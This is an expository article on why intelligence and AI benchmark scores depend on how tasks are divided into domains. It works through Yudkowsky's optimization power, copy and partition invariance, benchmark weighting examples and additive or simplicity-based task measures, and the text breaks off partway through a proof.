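# Invariance of intelligence scores under splitting and merging of domains

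## Scores that add up performance across domains

Some measures of intelligence are invariant under splitting and merging of domains, meaning that every score stays the same when one domain is divided into several or several are combined into one. Many measures combine results from different domains into one number. An intelligence test may add up marks for vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles, and an AI benchmark may average results over school subjects. The total then depends on both how well the test-taker did and how the designer divided the material. Suppose the designer of the intelligence test splits arithmetic into addition, multiplication and fractions, and still gives every domain equal weight. Arithmetic rises from a third of the total to three fifths, so scores can change even though nobody's answers have.

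The difficulty comes from the common view that intelligence involves doing well at many different things. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define it as an ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments". Anyone who wants to calculate a score from such a definition has to decide what counts as a range and how wide it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI theory, tried to do this in a few short essays in October 2008, and his proposal is simple enough to show where the difficulty arises.

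### Optimization power

The first half of the proposal is in Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It concerns an agent, meaning a person, an animal, a program or anything else that steers events towards some outcomes and away from others. Yudkowsky needs two ingredients: a ranking of the possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, and a way to say how large any set of outcomes is. When the outcomes are finite in number, counting will do. Take the outcome that the agent achieved, count the outcomes that rank at least as high (including that one), and divide by the number of all possible outcomes. A small fraction means that the agent hit a small target. Optimization power is the negative base-2 logarithm of this fraction, in bits:

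OP(x) = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as x ÷ number of all outcomes)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example in which an agent achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight outcomes, or one quarter, are at least that good, so the optimization power is 2 bits. The best outcome would have earned 3 bits, and the worst would have earned 0, since all eight outcomes are at least as good as the worst. *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* (2020) applies the same idea to actions, where the number of bits is the number of times one must halve the space of actions to get one as good as the action taken.

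Counting treats all outcomes as equally likely to happen without the agent, which they seldom are. The more general version replaces the count with a default probability distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing. A score of two bits then means that an outcome at least as good as the agent's had a one-in-four chance of happening anyway. The score depends heavily on the default. As a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out, getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the same taco is worth more bits in the desert. The commenter thinks that finding the right default distribution is nearly the whole problem.

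In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky argues against measuring intelligence by an agent's average utility because utilities have no fixed zero or unit. Adding 3 to all of an agent's utilities, or multiplying them all by 5, leaves its preferences unchanged, so comparing average utilities between agents with different goals is meaningless. Measuring in bits avoids this problem because the formula uses only the agent's ranking of outcomes.

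Scores in bits also have a drawback, which is that they can rank actions differently from expected utility. *Optimisation Measures: Desiderata, Impossibility, Proposals* (2023) describes a case with three equally likely outcomes, worth 0, 3 and 4 to the agent. One action guarantees the middle outcome, and another gives an even chance of the best or the worst. The safe action has the higher expected utility, 3 against 2, but the gamble earns more bits on average, about 0.79 against 0.58. So the choice of scale can change which action scores higher even on a single problem, with no domains to count.

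Bits are also a poor guide to difficulty. A reader called Toby gave Yudkowsky two problems that each require a string of ten million binary digits. The first requires that no two neighbouring digits be equal, and the second that the string play as a pleasant song when read as a music file. Only two strings solve the first problem, so a solution is worth 9,999,999 bits. Far more strings solve the second, so it is worth fewer bits, even though it is hard and a few lines of code solve the first. Yudkowsky replied that the first problem looks easy only to a mind that already sees the pattern, and that it is harder for someone trying random strings against a tester that reports only whether a string passes. That is a fair defence of the definition, but bits then measure how rare a success is, and rarity in one problem need not mean the same thing as rarity in another.

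### Efficient cross-domain optimization

Yudkowsky did not think optimization power was the same as intelligence. Robin Hanson, an economist who was debating the future of AI with him, objected that wealth and power also let people reach unlikely goals. In a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky answered that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits "in an arbitrary domain". A later commenter illustrated the difference with a village idiot who is told the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and can then achieve more than Einstein without having become any smarter.

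The second half of the proposal, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (28 October 2008), adds two conditions, efficiency and breadth. *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a notice from a 2012 series rereading Yudkowsky's essays, summarizes the first condition as dividing optimization power by the resources used, or by the amount of earlier optimization that went into building the system. Yudkowsky's main reason for this condition is that natural selection would otherwise seem highly intelligent. It produced the bee and the beaver, so it can work on very different problems, but it does so by running millions of actual experiments where an engineer would think for an afternoon.

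He soon conceded that the division was crude. One mind might get 40 bits from a trillion computing steps and another 80 bits from two trillion. The ratio is the same, but he suspected that the second mind was better designed. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* he calls the division "handwaving" and says he may have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and many pairs of minds can't be ranked.

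Yudkowsky claims that we admire humans for succeeding across domains without using excessive resources. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could do nothing but play chess. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's job. A human who watches both can learn both, and may then build a dam with a honeycomb structure. A tiger will follow a fleeing man, dodge when he dodges and wait under the tree he climbs, but it can't protect itself from poisoned meat, because nothing in its history prepared it for that.

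### The general form of a cross-domain score

Turning that claim into a number takes some vocabulary. A *task* is a single problem or environment on which someone can score an agent's performance: one chess game, one exam question, one dam. A *domain* is a group of tasks that a score treats as one unit. A *partition* divides a set of tasks into domains that do not overlap and leave nothing out. The *weight* of a domain is the share of the total score that it determines, and the weights sum to one. With k domains, the score of an agent A is

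Score(A) = w₁P₁(A) + w₂P₂(A) + … + wₖPₖ(A)

where Pᵢ(A) is the agent's performance in domain i and wᵢ is that domain's weight. The performances have to be on a common scale before anyone can add them, which is what bits were meant to provide; a scale from 0 to 1 is more usual in testing.

Very often the designer has no particular view about the weights and sets each to 1/k, where k is the number of domains. Equal weighting still involves a choice, because k depends on the partition. Any weighting of domains also weights the individual tasks, whether or not the designer intended it. For example, if performance in a domain is the plain average over its tasks, a domain with weight 1/5 gives each task a weight of 1/50 if it has ten tasks, and 1/10 if it has two.

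*Splitting* a domain means redescribing it as several domains, and *merging* means redescribing several as one. Neither changes the tasks or the agents, so neither provides new information about an agent, whereas adding new tasks can.

### How many domains?

Yudkowsky's proposal fits the general form only partly. Bits divided by resources can stand in for performance, though he himself doubted the division. He gives no weights and no rule for separating one domain from the next. He also uses "domain" at different scales within the essay. When he compares bees with beavers, hive-building and dam-building are two domains, and a human who does both crosses from one to the other. A few lines later he writes that every mind operates in some domain, and that the human one is something like "not too complicated processes in low-entropy lawful universes". That domain includes hive-building, dam-building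 and chess, so the number of domains a human covers drops from many to one.

The formula for optimization power includes a measure over outcomes, which fixes how much each possible result counts within a task. A score across domains needs a second measure, which fixes how much each task or domain counts in the total, and the formula does not supply it. Including every domain does not solve the problem either. Yudkowsky himself cites the "no free lunch" theorems, which he takes to rule out an agent that does well in all possible universes. In a comment on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Toby concluded that the set of domains presumably cannot include all of them, and asked which ones Yudkowsky meant.

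Measuring performance in bits seems to help because, as a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* observes, bits add up over independent systems. If a puzzle has eight possible states and a machine always leaves it in the best one, the machine earns 3 bits. On two such puzzles it earns 3 + 3 = 6 bits. If the puzzles are merged into a single task with 64 joint states, the machine reaches the best of the 64, which also earns 6 bits, so merging doesn't change the score in this case.

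This does not hold in general. Suppose the machine instead reaches the second-best state on both puzzles. Scored separately, they earn 2 + 2 = 4 bits. The merged task needs a single ranking of all 64 joint states, and a natural one adds the two ranks, with 1 for the best state. The machine's total is 4, and six joint states do at least that well, so the merged score is about 3.4 bits, more than half a bit lower. A different joint ranking would give a different answer. *Optimisation Measures* mentions additivity over independent events as a natural requirement for a measure of optimization, but leaves open how to formulate it.

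Even when bits do add up, the commenter was uneasy that the same machine seems to become more powerful just by being run twice. The suggested fix was to divide by the number of runs. That makes sense when one puzzle is repeated, but across different tasks the divisor has to be a number of tasks or domains, so the score again depends on how those are counted.

One reader, commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power*, complained that the domain itself was getting too little attention, and described a spectrum from fair roulette, where intelligence makes no difference, through blackjack, where it makes a little, to chess and Go. If roulette counts as its own domain, part of the total score depends on luck. A commenter on the essay about cross-domain optimization could not see how to characterize different domains mathematically, and added that one can define arbitrary domains anyway. The commenter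 did not pursue this objection, but if domains are arbitrary, so is their number, and a score that weights them equally is arbitrary too.

Hanson approached the same point through economics. He wanted Yudkowsky to think in terms of a production function, a formula that gives a system's output on a given task from its inputs and features. One can then ask how much the output rises when one input rises slightly and the rest stay fixed. Hanson wrote that the hard part was to abstract well, which meant grouping diverse tasks into aggregates of similar tasks, doing the same for inputs, and identifying which inputs count as "intelligence". He thought this was hard enough for humans, for whom there is a long record of how output varies with IQ and task, and it was not at all clear to him how to extend it to arbitrary systems.

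Yudkowsky's reply was mostly about how to value inputs and outputs. He granted that market prices put unlike goods on one scale, but said that somebody has to set the prices, and a society with stupid hedge funds will have stupid valuations. He also said that any diagram dividing a system into units is open to question, because creative minds often break such diagrams. For example, Kasparov could have beaten Deep Blue by kicking the computer off the table. This is a good reason to distrust fixed borders between domains, but it also makes it hard for anyone, including Yudkowsky, to measure how many borders an agent can cross.

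The gap does little harm in rough comparisons. *What is Intelligence?* (2013), from MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, describes its working definition as imprecise but useful, and the definition is precise enough to rank humans above beavers. A human does better than a beaver at nearly everything, so nearly every way of counting domains gives the same ranking. The way domains are counted begins to matter when each of two agents is better than the other at something.

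Hanson's phrase about "similar" tasks hints at what an answer would look like. Another reader of the 2008 essay suggested considering how easily an agent can carry a method from one domain to another, and Yudkowsky later explained separate domains in terms of learning. Both suggestions rely on something that stays the same when a designer renames the parts of a test. Which facts about tasks, or about the agents that perform them, could determine the domains or their weights without relying on the labels?

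## How splitting or merging a domain changes the score

Even with only two agents and two domains, the ranking can depend on how the domains are divided. Suppose a test covers board games and language, each scored from 0 to 1. Agent A scores 0.9 in board games and 0.3 in language, while agent B scores 0.4 and 0.6. With equal weights, A wins by 0.60 to 0.50. The designer then splits language into reading and writing, and each agent gets the same score on both parts as it did on language as a whole. With equal weights on the three domains, B wins by about 0.53 to 0.50.

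| Agent | Board games | Reading | Writing | Score, language as one domain | Score, language as two domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

B now has the higher score, although both agents perform exactly as before. Language's share of the total has risen from half to two thirds, and B is better at language.

### The effect of copies

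A *copy* is a task or domain on which every agent scores exactly as on another one. Some of the literature calls it a clone. Suppose a test has n equally weighted domains, and the designer replaces one of them with k copies. The test now has n + k − 1 domains, so the copies together have a weight of

k ÷ (n + k − 1)

where the original domain had 1/n. In a test with ten domains, splitting one into three copies raises its share from 10% to 25%, and every other domain drops from 10% to about 8.3%.

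The effect on an agent depends on how good it is at the copied domain. If S is the agent's old score and p is its performance in that domain, the new score is

S′ = S + (k − 1)(p − S) ÷ (n + k − 1)

Each added copy moves the score closer to p. A's score fell because A is worse at language than it is on average, and B's rose for the opposite reason.

By the same formula, an agent that is behind can overtake its rival only if it is better in the copied domain, so copies can't reverse the ranking when one agent beats the other in every domain. If the agent that is behind is better in the copied domain, enough copies will always put it ahead. A designer who is free to add copies can therefore choose the winner whenever each of two agents is better than the other in some domain. David Balduzzi and colleagues raised this problem for AI evaluation in 2018.

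Two properties would rule out such effects. A score has *copy invariance* if adding a copy changes no agent's score, and *partition invariance* if it stays the same however the tasks are divided into domains. An equal-weight average over domains has neither property.

### Near-copies and real divisions

Exact copies are rare in practice. Reading and writing are more likely to be *near-copies*, meaning that each agent scores almost the same in both. A rule that deletes only exact copies would miss these. In the example, the rule would count reading and writing once, because their scores are identical, and A would lead again. But if A scored 0.301 in writing instead of 0.300, the rule would count them as two domains and B would win. A useful remedy has to treat near-copies almost the same way as exact copies.

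A near-copy of a test, such as a second reading test with new questions, is still worth keeping because it is a fresh measurement, which makes the result depend less on luck. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) distinguishes how much evidence a test collects from how much weight that evidence gets. In its simulation, which held the total weight of each ability fixed, copies left the error in the estimates unchanged, while fresh independent measurements reduced it. A designer can get this benefit without the extra weight by averaging two near-copies and counting the average as one domain.

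Sometimes the agents perform differently on the parts that a split separates. Suppose language consists of 80 reading tasks and 20 writing tasks. A scores 0.2 in reading and 0.7 in writing, and B scores 0.65 and 0.4. Averaged over the 100 tasks, their language scores are still 0.3 and 0.6. If the designer splits language into reading and writing, A's overall score is 0.60 and B's is 0.48, so A stays ahead.

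The split changes two weights. Language rises from half of the total to two thirds, which helps B, and writing rises from a fifth of language to half of it, which helps A. If the parts had already counted equally within language, only language's share of the total would have changed, and the formula for copies would give the exact result however much the agents' scores differed between the parts.

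Splitting a domain along a real division may well improve a test. Someone who thinks writing matters as much as reading has good reason to give it more weight than 20 tasks out of 100 provide. But the designer could give writing more weight without splitting anything, and the importance of writing doesn't explain why language as a whole should count for more.

### Adding bits

As the example of the two puzzles showed, merging domains can also change a total measured in bits, and this can reverse a ranking. Suppose two independent outcomes are each equally likely by default to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, where higher is better. An agent gets 0.75 on both. The chance of doing at least that well on one outcome is one in four, so each outcome earns 2 bits, for a total of 4.

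Merging the two domains gives one domain that values only the sum of their outcomes, which is 1.5 for this agent. If the two outcomes are the coordinates of a point in a unit square, the points whose coordinates sum to at least 1.5 form a triangle in one corner. Its two shorter sides have length 0.5, so its area is 1/8. The agent therefore scores 3 bits in the merged domain instead of 4.

Merging independent domains can't raise the total score as long as doing at least as well in both domains counts as doing at least as well overall. The merged target then includes every result that was good enough in both domains, and usually some others, so it is at least as easy to hit. Some agents lose much more than others. A specialist that gets 0.969 on the first outcome and 0 on the second scores about 5 bits when the domains are separate, more than the all-rounder's 4. After the merger, its sum is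 0.969, and a sum at least that high has a 53% chance of occurring anyway, so the specialist scores about 0.9 bits, compared with 3 for the all-rounder.

Adding bits overstates the score when one domain is a copy of another. If a one-in-four outcome is described twice, the chance of doing at least as well on both descriptions is still one in four, so the correct score is 2 bits, but adding gives 4. Anyone who adds bits across domains therefore has to know how far the domains depend on one another.

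### Averaging over questions or over subjects

Many AI benchmarks can be scored by averaging over questions or over domains. MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, has 14,042 test questions in 57 subjects, and 1,534 of the questions are in professional law. That subject has a weight of 10.9% in an average over questions, but 1/57, or about 1.8%, in an average over subjects. A model that improves by ten percentage points in professional law gains 1.1 points on the first average and less than 0.2 on the second.

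The average over questions is partition invariant. Dividing professional law into contracts, torts and so on does not change the score, because each question keeps its weight of 1/14,042. But the average is not copy invariant, because adding a lightly reworded version of every professional law question would raise the subject's share to 19.7%. Each subject's weight also depends on how many questions the designers collected for it, which may have little to do with the subject's importance. A measure over tasks keeps the partition invariance but lets the designer choose the weights deliberately.

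Averaging over domains stops the number of questions in each domain from affecting the score, but makes the score depend again on how the domains are divided. *A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, scores AI systems in ten domains worth 10% each. The domains are based on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a psychological classification of human mental abilities. Storing and retrieving long-term memories are separate domains, so a system that can't store new memories loses 10 points out of 100. Merging the two into one memory domain, with half its weight on each, would leave nine equally weighted domains. Storage would then be worth 1/18 of the total, and the same system would lose only 5.6 points.

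### Overlapping benchmarks in practice

Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, measured how much such choices matter in physical AI, the field concerned with models that understand and act in physical space. They gathered scores for 51 models on 12 benchmarks, running some tests themselves to fill gaps, and compared how each pair of benchmarks ranked the models. Two pairs agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.86, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The first pair tests models on the positions, depth and number of objects in a single image. The second tests pointing, which means giving the location in an image that fits a description.

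An equal-weight average over the 12 benchmarks gives pointing 2/12 of the weight and reasoning about space in video 1/12. Navasardyan and Davtyan replaced each of two pairs of benchmarks with its mean, which left ten scores per model, and ranked the 51 models again. Of these, 22 moved by three or more places. Xiaomi's MiMo-Embodied-7B fell nine places and Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 fell eight. GPT-4o rose nine and Claude Sonnet 4 rose eight, because both are weak at pointing compared with their other results.

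The spread of scores may also contribute to such large moves. Models differ much more on the pointing benchmarks, with standard deviations of 18 and 20 points, than on the single-image pair, with 8 and 6. In a plain average of raw scores, a benchmark with widely spread results affects the ranking more than an equally weighted one where models score similarly. Counting pointing twice therefore affects the ranking more than double-counting a skill on which models differ less.

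It is harder to say whether merging the pairs was right. Two benchmarks can rank models alike because they test the same specific skill, or because some models are better at everything. To separate these explanations, Navasardyan and Davtyan used nine general tests of language and vision to estimate each model's overall capability, and removed its effect from the 12 benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmarks fell by about half, but the benchmarks within each merged pair still correlated at about 0.8, which is good evidence that they are near-copies. However, another pair, which correlated at 0.76 before this adjustment, stayed separate because it fell below the 0.8 level that distinguished the other two. A slightly lower cut-off would have merged it as well. Navasardyan and Davtyan accept that merging is a choice, and they don't present the new ranking as the correct one.

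Lin and Lin tested how adding exact copies of a benchmark changes model rankings. Their collection contains scores that AI developers reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. They took eight benchmarks one at a time, added four copies of each, and ranked the models again. Under a plain average of standardized scores, models moved 5.9 places on average.

The effect is this large because developers report few benchmarks for each model. The benchmark and its four copies make up only about 3% of the 152 columns, but the collection has about 15 scores per configuration. For a model with 15 scores, the copies raise the benchmark's share of the average from 1/15 to 5/19, or from 7% to 26%. So when results are missing, the n in the formula is the number of domains in which a particular agent has a score, and the same copies can affect one agent far more than another. Lin and Lin also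 tried a method that fits a curve to each benchmark to put easy and hard ones on a common scale of ability. With equal weights, the copies still moved models by 1.9 places on average.

Near-copies can also build up without anyone meaning to favour a domain. Lin and Lin looked at what happens when outside testers remeasure 13 of the benchmarks and the new results are added as separate columns. Under equal weighting, those benchmarks' share of the models' scores rose from 34% to 44%.

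### Partial corrections

Some designers give similar tasks less weight but still let larger groups of them count for more. METR, an organization that tests AI models, did this in its 2025 work on how long a task AI agents can complete. It grouped similar tasks into families and weighted each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Each task in a family of 16 thus has a weight of 1/4 before normalization, and the whole family has a weight of 4. That is four times the weight of a family with one task, whereas it would be 16 times if all tasks had equal weight and the same if all families did.

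In general, k copies in one family have a total weight proportional to √k. This compromise is defensible because ten similar tasks usually provide more evidence than one, though less than ten unrelated tasks would. But the score is still not copy invariant. In the example with agents A and B, B wins once language has more than 62.5% of the total weight. Under equal weighting, two copies of language are enough. If the copies form one family under the square-root rule, two copies give language 58.6% and A stays ahead, but three copies give it 63.4% and B wins.

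The rule also depends on how a designer divides the tasks into families. If the designer splits the family of 16 into four families of four, each has a weight of 2, and the total doubles from 4 to 8. Making every task its own family brings the total back to 16. The correction reduces the effect of adding tasks to a family, but the borders between families now matter as the borders between domains did.

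### When people choose the weights

A designer might try to keep the score from depending on how domains are divided by asking people how much each domain matters. Decision analysts have long asked such questions to help people choose between options, such as flats or traffic plans. They score each option on several attributes and take a weighted sum, which is the same formula as a cross-domain score. They often arrange the attributes in a *value tree*, where a broad objective branches into more specific attributes. The weight of an objective is by definition the sum of the weights of the attributes under it, so describing an objective in more detail should not change its weight.

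Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, tested whether people give an objective the same weight when it is split into more attributes. Their subjects assigned weights in value trees that always had three objectives, specified by three, four, five or six attributes. Subjects gave significantly more weight to the parts of a tree that had more detail. This happened with several methods of asking for weights, though the effect was somewhat weaker with methods that derived weights from judgements of whole options. Weber and colleagues explained the effect by saying that attributes come to mind more easily and stand out more when they are spelled out.

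A review by Morton and Fasolo (2009), *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, relates this "splitting bias" to a more general tendency to spread numbers fairly evenly over whatever parts one is shown. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* models a similar idea, in which people start from equal weights and adjust them too little. In Morton and Fasolo's example of choosing a flat, character is one of four criteria and has a weight of 0.11. If that is the buyer's true weight, but the buyer moves only halfway to it from equal weights, character gets 0.18, the midpoint of 0.25 and 0.11. If the analyst splits character into the appeal of the neighbourhood and the appeal of the building, the two parts start with 0.4 between them, as two of five criteria, and end up with about 0.26.

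The evidence for individuals is more mixed. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, points out that the early experiments used students and relied mainly on averages over large groups, which may not match any one person's opinion. In a later experiment that looked at individual answers, splitting an attribute could lower its weight as well as raise it. The published account, *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, adds that changing the structure of a tree may change the attributes' order of importance.

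Pöyhönen's explanation is that people's numbers mostly express a ranking, and that the weights then have to sum to one. Splitting an attribute can therefore raise or lower its measured weight, even if the person's order of preference stays consistent. Suppose someone gives 10 points to the least important attribute, 20 to the next, and so on. With three attributes, the most important one gets 30 of the 60 points, or half the weight, whether its true weight is 0.7 or 0.4. If its true weight is 0.7 and it is split into two equal parts, both parts still rank above the other attributes and together get 70 of 100 points, so its measured weight rises. If its true weight is 0.4 and the others have 0.35 and 0.25, both parts rank last and together get only 30 of 100 points, so its measured weight falls.

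It is uncertain how often this distorts real decisions. Pöyhönen had seen no reports of such biases from practical applications, but thought this was partly because practitioners did not check for them. Her small, preliminary experiments suggested that people show less bias when they understand the method better. She also proposed that analysts ask what happens to the weights when an attribute is divided, and have the decision maker work through any inconsistency until the weights of the parts add up to the weight of the whole.

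## Weights from a measure over tasks

If a designer first assigns weights to tasks and then sets each domain's weight to the sum of its tasks' weights, the parts of a domain always have the same total weight as the whole. The borders between domains then no longer matter, though the source of the task weights matters a great deal.

### The two properties

Let T be a finite set of tasks, and let P(A, t) be agent A's performance on task t, on a scale from 0 to 1. To score A, a designer also chooses a partition Π of T, so in general the score is a function S(A, T, Π).

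*Partition invariance* means that S(A, T, Π) = S(A, T, Π′) for every agent A and any two partitions Π and Π′ of the same tasks.

*Copy invariance* means that S stays the same for every agent when T gains a copy, wherever the designer puts it in the partition.

Copy invariance is harder to guarantee than partition invariance because it involves two different sets of tasks, one with an extra item, rather than two descriptions of the same set.

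### Additive weights

A *measure* over tasks, m, gives every set of tasks a weight in such a way that a whole weighs as much as its parts together. If domains D and E have no task in common, their combined weight is m(D) + m(E). The whole set T weighs 1. Let a domain's score be the weighted mean of its tasks:

P(A, D) = [sum of m(t) × P(A, t) over the tasks t in D] ÷ m(D)

The domain contributes m(D) × P(A, D) to the total. Here m(D) cancels, leaving only the sum of m(t) × P(A, t) over the domain's tasks. Every task is in exactly one domain, so adding up the domains gives

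Score(A) = sum of m(t) × P(A, t) over all tasks t in T

and the partition has dropped out of the formula. Every partition therefore gives the same total, including one that cuts across the original domains, such as a division of the same tasks into short and long ones.

In the example with agents A and B, A led by 0.60 to 0.50 when board games and language each had half the weight. Suppose the designer splits language into 80 reading tasks and 20 writing tasks. If these 100 tasks have equal weight, reading gets 0.4 of the total weight and writing gets 0.1.

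| Domain | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Reading | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| Writing | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Total | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The totals are the same as before the split, so additivity prevents a designer from changing the winner by splitting or merging domains. It doesn't determine who ought to win, since B would win under a measure that gave language more than 62.5% of the weight.

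Additivity doesn't guarantee copy invariance either, because it doesn't determine how the weights change when tasks are added. To keep every score the same when a task is copied, the designer has to split the original task's weight between it and the copy. Counting tasks is an additive measure, but it gives the copy a full weight of its own, so adding lightly reworded law questions to MMLU would raise law's share of the benchmark. A better measure would depend on something that doesn't grow just because the list of tasks gets longer.

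The proof also depends on using the same kind of mean within domains and across them. A designer who wants to penalize weak spots might take ordinary means within domains and then a weighted harmonic mean across them, which is 1 divided by the weighted average of the reciprocals. With language as one domain, A gets 1 ÷ (0.5/0.9 + 0.5/0.3) = 0.45. With reading and writing separate, A gets 1 ÷ (0.5/0.9 + 0.4/0.2 + 0.1/0.7), or about 0.37, because A's poor reading is no longer combined with its better writing in an ordinary mean. An agent that scores 0.4 on every task gets 0.4 either way, so A ranks above it before the split and below it afterwards. Using harmonic means at both levels would restore partition invariance, since the reciprocals would then add up over tasks as the performances did in the proof.

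### Equal weights and the principle of indifference

A rule that gives every listed domain equal weight can't be partition invariant. If there are two domains, D and E, splitting E into E1 and E2 lowers D's weight from 1/2 to 1/3. The score of an agent that performs perfectly in D and gets zero on everything else then also falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although the tasks are the same. The designer could declare the original partition official and make E1 and E2 share E's half, but that replaces the equal-weight rule with a measure, and the designer then has to defend the official partition.

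The same problem arose much earlier in probability theory. The *principle of indifference* holds that alternatives are equally probable if there is no known reason to favour one over another. The economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) and showed that it leads to contradictions. By this principle, someone who knows nothing about the area or population of countries should think a man as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France. Together, these judgements make him twice as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. But applying the principle directly to the British Isles and France makes the two equally likely. Keynes found it implausible that the number of names one knows for a region's parts should be evidence about its population.

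Contradictions also arise without any division into domains. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in *Indifference* (1989), imagines a factory that makes cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, and asks how likely it is that a cube's edge is under 1 cm. The answer is 1/2 if all edge lengths are equally likely, 1/4 if all face areas are, and 1/8 if all volumes are. A test made of square mazes has the same problem. Spreading weight evenly over side lengths of up to 20 cells gives mazes with sides under 10 about half of the total, but spreading it evenly over areas of up to 400 cells gives them about a quarter.

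Van Fraassen requires that equivalent descriptions of a problem receive the same answer, which is what partition invariance requires of a score. He considers it settled that the principle of indifference can't determine a single correct probability. But the weights in a test need not be probabilities, and a designer may have a reason for choosing them, such as giving reading more weight because the test is for librarians. The paradoxes of indifference count only against weights that come from having no view about which tasks matter more.

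### Minimum and maximum scores

Any rule that treats all listed domains alike and ignores copies has a serious drawback. This follows from a proof by Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, about choices between options when the probabilities of the possible states of the world are unknown. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, had compared decision rules for this problem by their axioms. Gustafsson's proof applies to tests if we treat states as domains and options as agents.

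Suppose agent X scores 0.8 in domain D and 0.4 in domain E, while agent Y scores 0.4 in D and 0.8 in E. A rule that treats the two domains alike must rank X and Y equally. Now suppose we split E into two copies and add a third agent, Z.

| Agent | D | E1 | E2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Z | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

If copies don't matter, X and Y are still equal. Y and Z each have two results of 0.8 and one of 0.4, so a rule that treats the three domains alike must rank Y and Z equal. X and Z are therefore equal, even though Z does as well as X in D and E2 and better in E1. The argument assumes that adding an agent doesn't change how the others compare, and that two agents equal to a third are equal to each other. Any score calculated for each agent separately meets both conditions.

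An additive measure avoids this result because it doesn't treat the listed domains alike. If D and E start with half the weight each, E1 and E2 get a quarter each after the split. X and Y then stay equal at 0.6, and Z scores 0.7.

Scoring an agent by its minimum or maximum result over all tasks instead fails to credit some improvements. Repeating a number doesn't change the smallest or largest number in a list, so both scores are copy invariant. They are also partition invariant, since the smallest of the domain minimums is the smallest result overall, and likewise for the maximums. But X and Z both have a minimum of 0.4 and a maximum of 0.8, so neither score distinguishes them. Gustafsson points out that the Hurwicz rule, which mixes the minimum and the maximum in fixed proportions, has the same defect.

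The loss is larger in a long test. One task that nobody can do gives everyone a minimum of zero, and one that everybody can do gives everyone a maximum of 1. The minimum makes sense when a single failure ruins the whole, as when one link of a chain breaks. It is a poor measure of breadth, because an agent can improve at 99 tasks out of 100 without raising its minimum.

Gustafsson also considers a rule that would treat two states as distinct only if some possible option has different outcomes in them. For a test, this would mean merging two domains unless some possible agent would score differently on them. He expects the rule to produce an enormous number of states, because some possible option would probably distinguish the two halves of almost any split. Considering only the available options would keep the number down, but adding an option could then change how the others rank.

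### Simplicity

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) weight each task by how simple it is to describe. They call a task an environment. The agent sends it actions, and the environment returns observations and rewards, with a total reward of at most 1. V(A, e) is agent A's expected total reward in environment e. Their set of tasks contains every such environment whose behaviour a computer program can specify. The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments and infinitely many equal positive weights would add up to more than 1.

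Their weights use *Kolmogorov complexity*, K(e), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes e. The program runs on a *reference machine*, an idealized general-purpose computer that the designer chooses. An agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(A) = sum of 2^(−K(e)) × V(A, e) over all environments e

Each extra bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight. An environment that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The weights sum to at most 1. The weight of a set of environments is the sum of its members' weights, so the score is the same however one groups the environments into domains.

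Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next. 10 is the correct answer on intelligence tests, so these tests already reward a preference for simplicity. Legg and Hutter also object that the weights in ordinary tests reflect the designers' culture and values, and they hope that a definition based on computation avoids this.

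Simplicity weights also limit the effect of copies. An environment e can have infinitely many variants that differ only in a number n shown in the corner of the screen. A program for variant n has to describe both e and n, which takes about K(e) + K(n) bits, so the variant's weight is about 2^(−K(e)) × 2^(−K(n)). Over all n, the factors 2^(−K(n)) sum to at most 1, so the total weight of the variants is at most about the weight of e alone.

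This estimate can go wrong when a label happens to contain information about e, which makes the pair cheaper to describe. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives a proof that covers such cases. He was concerned with weights on hypotheses, but the mathematics is the same:

1. Let W(e) be the combined weight of all variants that turn into e when a short, fixed program strips off their labels.
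2. These combined weights sum to at most 1 over all environments, and a program can approximate each of them from below.
3. For any weights with these two properties, there is a code that describes e in about log₂(1/W(e)) bits.
4. The shortest program for e can exceed this length only by some constant number of bits, c, which covers the instructions for decoding. So K(e) ≤ log₂(1/W(e)) + c.
5. Rearranging gives W(e) ≤ 2^c × 2^(−K(e)).

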